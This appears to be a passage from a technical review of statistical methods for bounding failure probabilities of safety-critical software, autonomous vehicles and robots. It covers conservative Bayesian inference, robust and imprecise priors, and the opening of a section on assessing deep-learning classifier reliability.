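Suppose the assessor gives the old system a 90% chance of having a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0001 and a 10% chance of having a pfd of 0.01. The new system then passes 1,000 tests. If the assessor gives it the same prior as the old one, these results practically rule out the higher pfd, and the expected pfd falls to 0.00010.

Now suppose the new design reduced the pfd in the bad case tenfold, so that the pfd is either 0.0001 or 0.001. The new system is at least as good as the old one in both cases. But the test would have exposed the defect in the old bad case, and it could easily miss the new one, because a system with a pfd of 0.001 has a 37% chance of passing. The posterior probability of the bad case is therefore 4.3%, and the expected pfd is 0.00014.

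In the general worst case, the new system has the same pfd as the old one, up to a certain threshold. If the old system's pfd is above that threshold, the new system's pfd equals the threshold, which is low enough for the system to pass the test but high enough to cause failures later. The table gives the expected pfd when the old system's distribution is Beta(0.9, 900) and the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse.

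| Failure-free demands on the new system | Old distribution used as the prior | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 | 0.00047 | 0.00050 |
| 10,000 | 0.000083 | 0.00014 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000089 | 0.000026 |

The shortcut is safe until testing starts, but after 100,000 demands it understates the worst case by a factor of three.

If the assessor is not certain that the new system is at least as reliable as the old one, the worst-case bound on its expected pfd cannot fall below a certain value. With 90% confidence and a Beta(1, 1000) distribution for the old system's pfd, that value is 0.000105. There was a 10% chance that the old system's pfd was lower than this, and a critic can assume that the new system is worse in exactly those cases.

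This limit disappears if the assessor believes the old system may be perfect. If the old system is perfect with probability 50% and the new one is no worse with probability 90%, both are perfect with probability at least 50% + 90% − 100%, or 40%. Suppose the assessor is also 99% sure that the old system's pfd is at most 0.001. After 10,000 demands without a failure, the bound for the new system is 0.000037. Without the belief in perfection, it would remain at about 0.001.

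### Two versions of a vehicle

Zhao and colleagues applied the same idea to autonomous vehicles. Version A has driven a certain distance without a fatality, and the company wants to show that version B is as safe as human drivers. The assessor believes with probability θ that A meets the engineering target, which is again a hundred times better than human drivers, and with probability φ that B's fatality rate is no higher than A's. The assessor is also certain that neither rate is below the floor of 10^−15 per mile. The same mathematics applies when an unchanged vehicle moves from city A to city B.

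If φ is greater than 1 − θ, the worst-case prior has three points.

| Prior probability | Version A | Version B | If θ = 90% and φ = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ + θ − 1 | just meets the target | just meets the target | 70% |
| 1 − θ | just worse than human drivers | just worse than human drivers | 10% |
| 1 − φ | as safe as the floor allows | just worse than human drivers | 20% |

Write p for the human rate, ε for the target, and nA and nB for the fatality-free miles of each version. A vehicle at the floor is practically certain to have a clean record, so

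posterior odds that B matches human drivers ≈ (φ + θ − 1) e^(−ε(nA + nB)) / [(1 − θ) e^(−p(nA + nB)) + (1 − φ) e^(−p nB)]

With θ at 90%, the formula gives the following distances, in millions of fatality-free miles, that B must drive for 95% confidence.

| Clean miles by A | φ = 100% | φ = 99% | φ = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 69 | 79 | 194 |
| 69 million | 0 | 19 | 177 |
| 358 million | 0 | 0 | 161 |
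| 10 billion | 0 | 0 | 258 |
| 100 billion | 0 | 867 | 1,167 |

Zhao and colleagues give the 177 million as "around 170 million". If φ is 100%, every mile driven by A counts as a mile driven by B. A 1% doubt adds 19 million miles to the distance B must drive. With a 20% doubt, 69 million miles driven by A reduce that distance by only 17 million.

In the last result, B needs more miles than the 69 million A needed to support the same claim, which looks paradoxical. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had a direct 90% belief that A met the target, but has only the weaker belief that B is no worse than A. If the engineering arguments that justified the 90% for A apply equally to B, the assessor should say so, and B then needs 69 million miles whatever A has done. After A has driven 69 million miles, the comparison with A reduces B's test below 69 million miles only if φ is above about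 95%.

### When success in A weakens the case for B

In the last column of the table, the distance falls until A has driven about 358 million miles and then rises. A vehicle that just meets the target has only a 34% chance of driving 10 billion miles without a fatality, while a vehicle at the floor is almost certain to do so. A clean record that long therefore suggests that A is at the floor. In the worst-case prior, B is unsafe whenever A is at the floor, so evidence that A is this safe is also evidence that B is unsafe.

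With φ at 99%, this effect appears much later. B needs no testing once A has driven about 93 million miles, and needs it again only after A has driven about 14 billion miles.

A sensible engineer would not lose confidence in a new version because the old one had performed very well. The effect arises because the assessor has stated only an overall probability that B is no worse than A, so a critic could assign all the doubt to cases where A is exceptionally good. If the assessor could instead say that B is no worse with probability 80% whatever A's true rate is, the distance required of B would fall steadily towards 144 million miles as A's record grew.

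That stronger belief needs its own justification. It may be reasonable when engineers have just repaired obvious defects in a vehicle, but it is harder to defend when the vehicle is already nearly perfect, because almost any change in its safety would be for the worse.

### Grounds for believing that a change is safe

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, examined how the evidence that a new system B improves on an existing system A determines what an assessor may claim about the improvement. If the evidence is that B came from a better development process, it applies to systems from that process in general. B could still be worse than A if B is unusually poor for its process or A is unusually good for its own. The argument is more direct if engineers made B by adding an independent safety monitor to A, because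 B should then fail only on demands where A would also have failed. The remaining doubt is whether the addition introduced a fault.

Test environments can also support such a belief. Suppose testers make difficult demands more frequent than in real use but leave each type of demand otherwise unchanged. If the system fails more often on the difficult types, its pfd in service must be lower than in the test. But testers may have chosen those types only because earlier products tended to fail on them. The argument then supports a claim about the expected pfd, which is weaker than a claim about this system's true pfd.

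Industry already uses informal versions of this reasoning. Littlewood and colleagues mention the US Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) process, which clears a new medical device if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one. The much stricter IEC 61508 standard allows past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako and colleagues think this restriction wastes useful evidence, since small changes can ruin reliability but rarely do.

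Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had quantified the belief that a replacement was no worse. They suggest 50% as a conservative value after a bug fix, because programmers who try to remove a fault succeed more often than they make things worse. Setting φ to 50% would be of little use for the vehicle, because B would need 303 million clean miles after A's 69 million, more than the 275 million that the classical method requires without evidence from A.

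Engineers can also be badly wrong when they are confident that evidence from an earlier system carries over to a new one. The inertial platform of the Ariane 4 rocket was reused in Ariane 5 because engineers believed the new rocket would be no more demanding. Littlewood and colleagues cite this as a famous case in which that belief was mistaken.

A change of surroundings is sometimes easier to measure than a change of software. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an unchanged vehicle as the season changes from winter to summer. In their invented example, 14% of driving scenarios are adverse in winter and 9% in summer, and they use this difference to motivate a φ of 90%. The assessor is also 80% sure, for each season, that the chance of failure per scenario is at most 0.0001, and wants to claim that it is at most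 0.001 in summer.

They estimate that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. A direct calculation from the same beliefs gives about 160 for an assessor who already has 200 failure-free summer scenarios. By either figure, the winter scenarios count for less than a fifth as much as the same number of summer ones. The percentages of adverse scenarios are good evidence for φ only if the analysts have correctly identified what makes driving dangerous for this vehicle. For example, an automated system may have trouble with low summer sun, which a list based on human accidents would not include.

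### Several products of one process

A supplier may have no direct predecessor of a system but may have made a series of successful products in the same way. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, assume that the development process has some unknown probability of producing a perfect system, independently for each product. The assessor knows only that the earlier products have not failed so far.

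In the simplest version, every imperfect system has the same known pfd, π. A process that makes perfect systems with probability t then has the following chance of producing k systems that each pass n demands:

[t + (1 − t)(1 − π)^n]^k

If the assessor states only one belief about t, such as a 5% doubt that t is at least 90%, the worst-case prior puts all the probability at 90% or just below. All the processes it allows are then practically the same, so no record of earlier products can change the assessor's belief. The assessor therefore has to add a second belief, such as a 10% doubt that t is at least 99%. The table shows how the 5% doubt changes.

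| Earlier products | Clean demands on each | Pfd of an imperfect product | Doubt that the process makes at least 90% perfect systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.000001 | 4.96% |

Running each product a hundred times longer adds nothing in the second row, because 10,000 demands would already have exposed any imperfect product. More products help a great deal, but few makers of reactor protection systems have built 50 similar ones. If imperfect products fail only once in a million demands, the ten clean records provide almost no evidence.

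Nobody knows the pfd of the imperfect products, so Zhao and colleagues replace it with R, the probability that the process makes a system that is imperfect but still passes its n demands. With one stated belief about t and one about R, ten successful products increase the doubt that at least 90% of the process's systems are perfect from 5% to 5.7%. The clean records rule out processes that make unreliable systems. In the worst case, the remaining process makes slightly fewer than 90% perfect systems, and the rest are reliable but imperfect.

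To avoid this, the assessor needs two beliefs about t, one about R, and an upper limit on R that they are certain of. In one example with a limit of 6%, the doubt falls from 5% to 3.5% after ten products and to 0.8% after 50. If the limit is 9.99%, it rises to 5.2% after ten. The result depends on the assessor being certain that the process rarely makes systems whose faults escape a long test, which is largely what the supplier is trying to show.

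Zhao and colleagues suggest that a regulator and a plant operator could use the model to negotiate, first agreeing on the bounds and then arguing about how confident to be in each. This would at least show where they disagree, but seven numbers are a lot to justify from a general belief that the systems built before were good.

### Starting with a small fleet

Evidence for a new system can also come from its own early service. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turns the staged reasoning described earlier for aircraft into a method for deciding how fast a fleet may grow. The operator chooses an acceptable chance of a mishap in the next period, and the method gives a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation that keeps the risk within that limit. Each period without a mishap extends the horizon.

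In the survival formula for possibly perfect systems, the worst-case risk depends only on P0, the initial probability of perfection, and on how long the next period is compared with the clean record so far. The table shows how far the fleet may go if the operator accepts a 1% chance of at least one mishap.

| Initial probability of perfection | Next period, as a share of all clean operation so far | After a clean year, for a fleet of constant size |
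|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.7% | 13 days |
| 90% | 29% | 3.5 months |
| 95% | 71% | 8.5 months |
| 99% | no limit | no limit |

A growing fleet uses up its allowance sooner. If a fleet with P0 at 90% has grown steadily from nothing over the year and keeps growing at the same pace, the allowance lasts about seven weeks instead of 3.5 months. Bishop and colleagues use this relationship in reverse to find a production rate that keeps the risk within the limit.

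The small risk in each period adds up. With P0 at 90%, the fleet needs about nine such periods to increase its total distance tenfold, and the chance of a mishap in at least one of them can be as high as 7%. A regulator who approves each period separately could overlook the cumulative risk.

The start is the most dangerous part because, without a clean record, the worst case is that an imperfect vehicle fails at once. The chance of a mishap on the first trip can then be as high as 10%, so the operator needs evidence from simulation or supervised driving before the first stage. Strigini (2025) proposed a "backup" claim, a weaker bound that should hold even if the main claim is wrong. For example, if engineers are certain that an imperfect vehicle would have a mishap on at most one trip in 10,000, the risk on the first trip falls from 10% to 0.001%. The backup stops helping after roughly 10,000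 clean trips, because by then the record itself has made higher rates unlikely.

Staged deployment makes sense for a self-driving crane in a closed factory, where a few informed people bear the risk. On public roads, the early stages also expose pedestrians who never agreed to take part. The method can calculate the risk to them, but people still have to decide whether 1% is acceptable.

### Frequent updates

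All of these methods assume that the assessor knows when the system has changed and has a reason to trust the change. This assumption is a serious problem for autonomous vehicles. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, note that the vehicles change continuously and that repeating a large road test for every version seems unaffordable. Waymo's vehicles drive just over 4 million miles a week, so a software version that stayed in service for six weeks would cover only about 25 million miles.

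Small doubts about each update accumulate. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that each new version is no worse than the one before. After 20 updates, the assessor can guarantee only 80% confidence that the latest version is no worse than the first. In the earlier table, lowering φ from 99% to 80% raises the distance required of the new version from 19 million to 177 million miles.

It is also unclear where the 99% would come from. An engineer can read a repair to conventional code and judge what else it might affect, but retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in any situation, including ones it used to handle well. Developers can run the new version through recorded and simulated scenarios, but this only shows that it is no worse on those scenarios. They could also look at how often past updates made the vehicle less safe. By the rule of succession, they would need 98 updates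 with no deterioration to reach 99%. They also cannot tell whether an update changed the rate of fatal crashes when each version drives too little to have a fatal crash.

Researchers have made some progress on related problems. Salako and Muhammad describe a 2024 extension by Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini that combines evidence from operation before a change with prior confidence that the system has no faults, which helps when there is little data from after the change. In their 2026 article, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

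A developer can make φ easier to defend by limiting what an update may change. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a conventional safety monitor might keep the vehicle's overall failure rate roughly constant while the learned driving software changes. They acknowledge that this is an approximation, because new driving software makes new mistakes and the monitor may be worse at catching them. Still, engineers can verify a fixed monitor once and then test it against the mistakes of each new release. This gives the assessor firmer grounds for a belief about that release than a general expectation that updates are improvements.

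## What other methods work without a full prior?

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) starts from a few stated probabilities and gives only the least favourable answer consistent with them. Some assessors know more, and may have a complete prior that they mostly trust or know the average failure rate of similar equipment. Others have no prior belief they would defend to a regulator. Statisticians have methods for all of these cases, and several of these methods use a set of priors instead of a single one, as CBI does.

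### A prior with room for error

In *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, Berger defines the field as "the study of the sensitivity of Bayesian answers to uncertain inputs". Its motive is that nobody can elicit a prior exactly, especially in a limited time, a point that *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) attributes to Berger. Robust analysis measures how much the resulting errors in the prior affect the answers.

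Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied a version that has become common. The assessor states a base prior π0 and a fraction ε of it that could be wrong. The set then contains every prior of the form

π = (1 − ε)π0 + εq

where the contamination q can be any distribution at all. The analyst updates all of these priors and reports the lowest and highest answers. Cuzzolin (2026), in *Statistical inference with belief functions*, gives a general formula for the lowest posterior probability over sets of this kind. For confidence that the pfd is below a bound, it becomes

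lowest confidence = (1 − ε)A / [(1 − ε)(A + B) + εM]

Here A is the probability, under the base prior, that the pfd is below the bound and the system produces the observed record. B is the same probability, but with the pfd above the bound. M is the highest probability of that record for any single pfd above the bound.

Suppose the base prior is Beta(1, 10000), with an expected pfd of 0.0001, and the assessor allows 10% contamination. The table shows confidence that the pfd is below 0.001.

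| Record | Base prior alone | Range with 10% contamination |
|---|---|---|
| No testing | over 99.9% | 90% to over 99.9% |
| 1,000 demands, no failures | over 99.9% | 95.7% to over 99.9% |
| 4,602 demands, no failures | over 99.9% | 99.8% to over 99.9% |
| 4,602 demands, 10 failures | 86% | 0.04% to 99.9% |

The doubtful 10% of the prior hardly affects the conclusion after the long clean test, but almost entirely determines it after ten failures. The base prior alone still gives 86% confidence after ten failures, although the observed failure frequency is more than twice the bound. But under that prior, the expected number of failures in the whole test was only about 0.5. The right contamination makes ten failures thousands of times more likely, so it dominates the posterior even with a weight of 10%. Statisticians call this dilation, which *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse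 Problems* (2019) describes as a posterior range wider than the prior range.

Salako and Muhammad explain how robust Bayesian analysis differs from CBI. A robust analyst looks at the gap between the two ends of the range of results. If the gap is small, not knowing the prior does little harm. An assessor using CBI checks only whether the worse end is acceptable.

ε is hard to choose, because an expert who can't state an exact prior is unlikely to know what fraction of it is wrong. An analyst can instead report the value of ε at which the claim fails. In the example, after 4,602 demands without a failure, the lowest confidence stays above 99% until ε reaches 41%. A reviewer can then judge whether 41% of the prior could be wrong, which is easier than choosing ε in advance.

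Another objection is that arbitrary contamination is too harsh, because it lets a critic put all of the doubt on one exact pfd. Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, allowed only contaminations that leave the prior with a single peak in the same place. In a bell-curve example with 10% contamination, the probability of a region that had 95% under the base prior ranged from 94.5% to 95.1% when the observation was close to what the prior predicted, and from 86.1% to 96.3% when it was further away. In another example, five electronic components had lasted 6,500 hours in total, and the probability that their mean life exceeded 800 hours was between 91% and 96%. These ranges are narrow enough to be useful, but partly because the single-peak rule stops a critic from concentrating the doubt just above a safety bound, where it would most weaken the claim.

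### A set of Beta priors

An assessor with no base prior can start from a whole family of priors instead. This approach belongs to the theory of imprecise probability, which represents uncertainty by ranges of probabilities. In the imprecise Beta model, due to the statistician Peter Walley, the assessor fixes only the strength of the prior, s, which is the number of demands it counts for. The prior mean, t, can be anything between 0 and 1. In the notation used earlier, a = st and b = s(1 − t). After k failures in n demands, the expected pfd is (k + st)/(n + s), so over the whole set it ranges

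from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s)

Before the test, the range is 0 to 1. With s = 2 and no failures in 1,000 demands, it narrows to 0 to 2/1,002, or about 0.002. These ranges represent ignorance more faithfully than the uniform prior does.

The zero at the lower end is uninformative because it comes from priors whose mean was already practically zero. A safety assessor needs the upper end. The most pessimistic prior in the set is equivalent to two failures before testing starts, so 99% confidence in a pfd below 0.001 under every prior in the set requires 6,635 failure-free demands. The uniform prior requires exactly the same total when the record contains one failure, because that prior is already equivalent to one failure.

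The upper end is almost proportional to s. With 1,000 failure-free demands, it is 0.001 for s = 1 and 0.0099 for s = 10. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) applies the model to several components failing together and finds values of s from 1 to 10 reasonable, so the choice of s can still change the upper end by a factor of about ten.

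The set also contains only Beta priors, so the lower end of its range is not a worst case over all priors that someone might hold. After 4,602 clean demands, the set's lowest confidence in the 0.001 bound is 94.4%, but the assessor described earlier, who gave a 90% probability to a pfd of 0.0011 and 10% to 0.0001, would be only 92% confident.

A set containing every possible prior would remove this objection, but no record could then change its conclusions. The set would include a prior with all its probability on a pfd of 0.01 and another with all its probability on 0.5. A million successes leave both unchanged, because Bayes' rule cannot give probability to a value that had none. The expected pfd would still range from 0 to 1. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* (2022) states the general result that no data set can produce an informative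 answer when the set contains every prior. Yet according to *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007), Walley proved that this set is the only coherent model satisfying two principles of prior ignorance. Walley offered smaller "near-ignorance" sets, such as the imprecise Beta model, as a practical alternative.

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2015) suggests that robustness and learning conflict to some degree. If every model in a set must give the observed data nearly the same probability, the answers are stable but the analyst learns nothing from the data. If the analyst relaxes that condition, the data become informative, but the answers can change greatly with the prior. Every method in this section has to compromise between the two. The imprecise Beta model does so by limiting the weight any prior in the set can have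 relative to the data, and CBI does so by requiring every prior to agree with the assessor's stated probabilities.

Utkin, Zatenko and Coolen (2009), in *Combining imprecise Bayesian and maximum likelihood estimation for reliability growth models*, defend such a set as "not a class of reasonable priors, but a reasonable class of priors". They apply one to software that developers are still debugging, where the failure probability changes with each repair. Using sets of priors for every unknown could make the ranges very wide, so they use a set only for the failure probability and choose the growth parameters that best fit the data. This keeps the range narrow enough to be useful, but it leaves out uncertainty about how much the repairs helped.

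### When the record contradicts the prior

A single Beta prior hides disagreement between the prior and the test. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed frequency, and the posterior can be just as narrow when the two are far apart as when they agree. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, point out that a set of priors can have the same fault. If the strength s is fixed and the prior mean lies between t1 and t2, the range of posterior means has width

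s(t2 − t1)/(s + n)

which does not depend on the number of failures. The remedy is to let the strength vary as well. If it lies between s1 and s2, the width is the value above, calculated with s2, plus

d × n(s2 − s1)/[(s1 + n)(s2 + n)]

where d is the distance from the observed frequency to the nearest prior mean in the set. The extra term is zero when the record agrees with the prior and grows as they move apart.

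Suppose an assessor puts the prior mean between 0.0001 and 0.0002. The table gives the range of the expected pfd after 5,000 demands, first with a fixed strength of 10,000 demands and then with a strength anywhere from 1,000 to 10,000.

| Failures in 5,000 demands | Fixed strength | Range of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000067 to 0.000133 | 0.000017 to 0.000133 |
| 1 | 0.000133 to 0.000200 | 0.000133 to 0.000200 |
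| 20 | 0.00140 to 0.00147 | 0.00140 to 0.00337 |

With 20 failures, the fixed-strength range stays just as narrow, even though the observed frequency of 0.004 is twenty times the highest prior mean. The other range is almost thirty times as wide, which shows that the answer depends on how far the assessor trusts the prior. After a record with no failures, only the lower end moves, so the extra width does not affect a safety claim. *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* (2016) uses the same approach for systems made of several types of component, where a single prior would give "a false sense of certainty".

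Walter and Coolen also designed a boat-shaped set of parameters that narrows the range further when the data agree especially well with the prior. This extra narrowing is less attractive for critical software, because such agreement can be weak evidence that the prior was right. If the prior predicts one failure in a test and one occurs, a pfd twice as high would have produced exactly one failure almost as often.

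### Single priors that claim less

Some methods keep a single prior but try to build fewer assumptions into it. The simplest case is equipment with a known average failure rate but an unknown spread around it. The constrained uninformative prior, the variant of the Jeffreys prior with a chosen mean mentioned earlier, suits this case. According to Troffaes and colleagues, Atwood derived it by maximising entropy, a measure of spread, while holding the mean fixed. For a small mean pfd m, it is close to a Beta prior with strength 1/(2m).

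The strength therefore depends on the mean. A mean of 0.01 counts as 50 demands, and a mean of 0.0001 counts as 5,000. An assessor who states a more optimistic mean also claims more evidence for it, probably without noticing.

Troffaes and colleagues give an example with four redundant components. Of 36 recorded failure events, 35 involved one component and one involved two. They estimate the probability that a failure event disables all four, which had never happened. A constrained prior with a mean of 0.005 gives a probability of 0.001, while a uniform prior gives 0.025, or 23 times as much. They call this variation "somewhat alarming". With s = 2 and nothing known about the mean, the imprecise version gives a range of 0 to 0.053, which at least shows how little can be learned about this probability from the 36 events.

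An assessor who lacks a reliable mean for the prior may still know which test results would be surprising. A weakly informative prior uses this knowledge to exclude absurd values without expressing a detailed opinion about the rest. To check such a prior, the assessor draws many pfds from it, simulates a test record for each, and compares the simulated records with what engineers would expect.

Beta(1, 10000) and Beta(0.1, 88), for example, both give a 67% chance of completing 5,000 demands without failure, so an engineer asked only about clean tests could not choose between them. But the first gives a 0.002% chance of ten or more failures and the second a 13% chance, and most engineers would have an opinion about which is more realistic. The choice matters even if the test turns out clean, because the expected pfd is then 0.000067 under the first prior and 0.000020 under the second. The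 second is lower, even though that prior allows for terrible systems, because it puts so much of its remaining probability near zero. The assessor should therefore simulate bad records as well as good ones. Even then, no simulated test of 5,000 demands can show whether a prior is reasonable for pfds around one in a billion.

A third kind of prior is useful when old data may not apply to the new system. The assessor mixes a prior based on the old record with a vague one, and Bayes' rule adjusts their weights according to how well each predicted the new test results. Suppose an earlier version handled 10,000 demands without failure, giving roughly a Beta(1, 10000) prior. The assessor gives this prior a weight of 80% and a vague Beta(1, 100) prior the other 20%, then tests the new version on 1,000 demands.

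| Failures in the new test | Weight on the old record | Expected pfd, mixture | Expected pfd, old record at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.00011 | 0.00009 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.00051 | 0.00018 |
| 5 | 0.04% | 0.0054 | 0.00055 |

After five failures, the old record has almost no weight in the calculation. Without the mixture, it would have reduced the estimate tenfold. The mixture is a sensible safeguard when failures occur, but a test without failures is less informative than the first row suggests. The weight on the old record rises to 98% in that row because the expected number of failures under the vague prior is ten. If the assessor were really worried that the new version has a pfd of 0.001, that alternative would have a 37% chance of passing, and the weight would rise only to 91%.

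### Estimates for a robot at work

A robot that operates out of contact with people may need to revise its failure estimates during a mission. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework for this that models a mission as a set of states, such as inspecting, cleaning and travelling, with a rate for each possible move between them. The framework estimates each uncertain rate as a range. A model checker, a program that calculates how a probabilistic model behaves, then converts these ranges into ranges for the chance of mission failure and the energy needed.

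The first of the framework's two estimators is for singular events, such as catastrophic damage or the completion of a difficult one-off task. These happen at most once before the robot or its mission changes, so the record is always a period t without the event, and its likelihood for a rate λ is e^(−λt). Engineers state only the probabilities that λ lies in each of two or more intervals. Zhao and colleagues prove that the highest expected rate comes from a prior with one point in each interval, and the lowest from a prior with all its probability at the ends of the intervals. Unlike earlier CBI results, this gives both limits, which the robot needs because the cautious estimate is the upper limit for damage and the lower limit for finishing a task.

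In the case study, the engineers were about 88% sure that the rate of catastrophic damage was below 10^−8, and gave about 10% to a rate between 10^−8 and 10^−7 and 2% to a higher one. If these are rates per hour, the theorem gives a range from 10^−9 to about 7 × 10^−6 after 1,000 hours without damage. The upper limit is 700 times the 10^−8 bound, and nearly all of it comes from the 2% belief in a higher rate, which doesn't specify how high the rate could be. After a million hours without damage, the upper limit falls to 2.6 × 10^−8.

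The theorem limits the expected rate, not the true one, so Zhao and colleagues go too far when they call the estimates robust in the sense that the true rate lies within the range. The stated beliefs allow a true rate of 5 × 10^−8, for example. At that rate, the robot would have a 95% chance of completing the million hours undamaged, and if it did, the range would exclude the true rate.

The second estimator is for regular events, such as failed attempts at cleaning. It uses a set of Gamma priors with a range of means λ0 and a range of strengths t0, measured in hours or minutes of observation. After n events in time t, each prior gives an expected rate of

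(n + t0λ0)/(t + t0)

and the limits occur at the ends of the two ranges. Suppose engineers expect 0.016 to 0.018 failures a minute and trust this as much as 10 to 20 minutes of observation. If the robot then fails once in 30 minutes, the estimate becomes 0.026 to 0.030. In separate experiments, the range closed in on the true rate when the prior range contained it. When the prior range was wrong and the engineers had placed strong trust in it, the estimator needed many more observations to recover.

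In the case study, a simulated underwater vehicle inspected six mooring chains at a floating wind farm and cleaned them with a water jet where necessary. Its plan had to keep the probability of mission failure to 5% or less and the expected energy use within the remaining battery charge. Among the plans that met both requirements, it chose one that cleaned the most chains. At the third chain, every plan qualified at first, so the vehicle chose to clean all the remaining chains. Its first attempt failed, which used energy and raised the estimated failure rate, so the plan to clean them all no longer qualified. A second failure ruled out two more plans, and the third attempt succeeded. By the time it started on the last chain, the vehicle had cleaned three, skipped one and found one already clean.

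Zhao and colleagues timed the calculations for a six-chain mission over ten runs. The vehicle had 64 plans to check at the first chain, 32 at the second, and half as many at each chain after that. The times were consistent from run to run and short enough for this mission, and the model checker took up nearly all of the time, with little spent on the two estimators. But the number of plans doubles with every chain added, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that scale is a limitation. Finding out whether robots that use the method damage fewer chains than robots that use a single estimate would take a comparison over many missions.

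### Testing without a prior

A classical test, such as the earlier one of 4,603 demands without a failure, needs no prior. The rule is the same for every supplier, and an inspector can check that a supplier followed it without judging anyone's opinions.

The resulting 99% confidence describes the test, not the particular system that passed it. Walley (2002), in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*, adds that after the data are observed, we may even know for certain that a confidence interval is wrong. For example, if a valve in the protection system is known to stick once in 500 demands, the system's pfd is at least 0.002, but the system still has about one chance in 10,000 of passing the test. If it passed, the classical method would give 99% confidence in a bound already known to be false.

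Belief functions can also be calculated without a prior. In the version Cuzzolin traces to Glenn Shafer, the plausibility of a pfd is its likelihood divided by the highest likelihood of any pfd. After 4,603 demands without a failure, no pfd of 0.001 or more has a plausibility above 1%, so the degree of belief that the pfd is below 0.001 is 99%, the same as the classical confidence. An assessor who later obtains a prior can combine it with these plausibilities to get the Bayesian posterior. Without a prior, neither the 99% degree of belief nor the classical confidence is the probability that the pfd is below 0.001.

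Walley found a way to get a classical guarantee from a set of priors. Each prior in the set mixes a base prior with any other distribution, which gets slightly more than half the weight (about 50.3% for a 99% claim). The lowest confidence over this set that the pfd is below 0.001 reaches 99% only when the record is at least 100 times as probable under the base prior as under any pfd of 0.001 or more. If the true pfd is 0.001 or more, the ratio for that pfd averages one, so it can reach 100 in at most 1% of cases. The guarantee holds for any base prior, even if testers keep checking the results and stop when they like, which a classical test allows only if it was designed for that.

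This approach requires more testing. With the Beta(1, 10000) base prior, the claim needs about 5,000 clean demands instead of 4,603, and with a uniform base prior it needs about 14,200. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* also finds that Walley's intervals are wider than classical ones in the standard problem of estimating an average.

### Matching the method to the knowledge

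| What the assessor can defend | Suitable method | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A complete prior, with some doubt about it | Robust Bayesian analysis | The doubtful fraction is hard to judge |
| A few probabilities | CBI, or the two-sided version for singular events | Little can follow from weak beliefs |
| Ranges for the mean and for how far to trust it | A set of Beta or Gamma priors | Leaves out priors of other shapes |
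| The mean alone | A constrained uninformative prior | A lower mean automatically gets more weight |
| Which test results would be surprising | A weakly informative prior | Simulated tests cannot check the shape near zero |
| The record of a similar system | A mixture prior | A clean test cannot show that the old record misleads |
| Nothing | A classical test or the imprecise Beta model | No probability for this particular system, or a range that depends on s |

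CBI is usually the safest Bayesian method for protection software with no recorded failures, because each individual prior in the table, and each set limited to one family, depends on an unjustified assumption about the prior's shape near zero or just above the bound. Sets of Beta or Gamma priors are better suited to equipment that fails occasionally, where the record can contradict the prior and the assessor needs to know when that happens.

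A regulator and a supplier who cannot agree on a prior could use Walley's method. The supplier would choose the base prior before testing, and the regulator would not have to believe it. An unrealistic choice would make the supplier's test longer without raising the chance that a bad system passes.

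## Do these methods carry over to large AI models?

Every method described so far, with or without a prior, needs a record of trials that resemble real use. Such a record is harder to obtain for a neural network, which learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written rules. Researchers have begun applying these methods to classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and have used some Bayesian tools on language models. Few published studies try to bound the rate of rare, harmful failures.

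### Dividing up a classifier's inputs

A classifier that recognises a photograph may get it wrong after a change too small for a person to notice, so testers also need to try inputs close to the ones they have. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, divide the possible inputs into m small cells. For each cell they estimate the chance w that the next input falls there, and the share λ of inputs from that cell that the network misclassifies. The probability of misclassifying the next input is then

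λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₘλₘ

Zhao and colleagues' worked example comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1 and belongs to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. They estimated from the data that points of different classes are at least about 0.004 apart. They then cut the square into 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004 and assumed that all points in a cell belong to the same class. This let them draw new points in a cell, run the network on them and count its mistakes without anyone having to label the points. They took the weights from a smoothed map of the existing data.

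The average error over all cells was 0.0030, and weighting the cells by expected use raised it to 0.0049. The network made most of its mistakes near the border between the classes, where inputs were also common.

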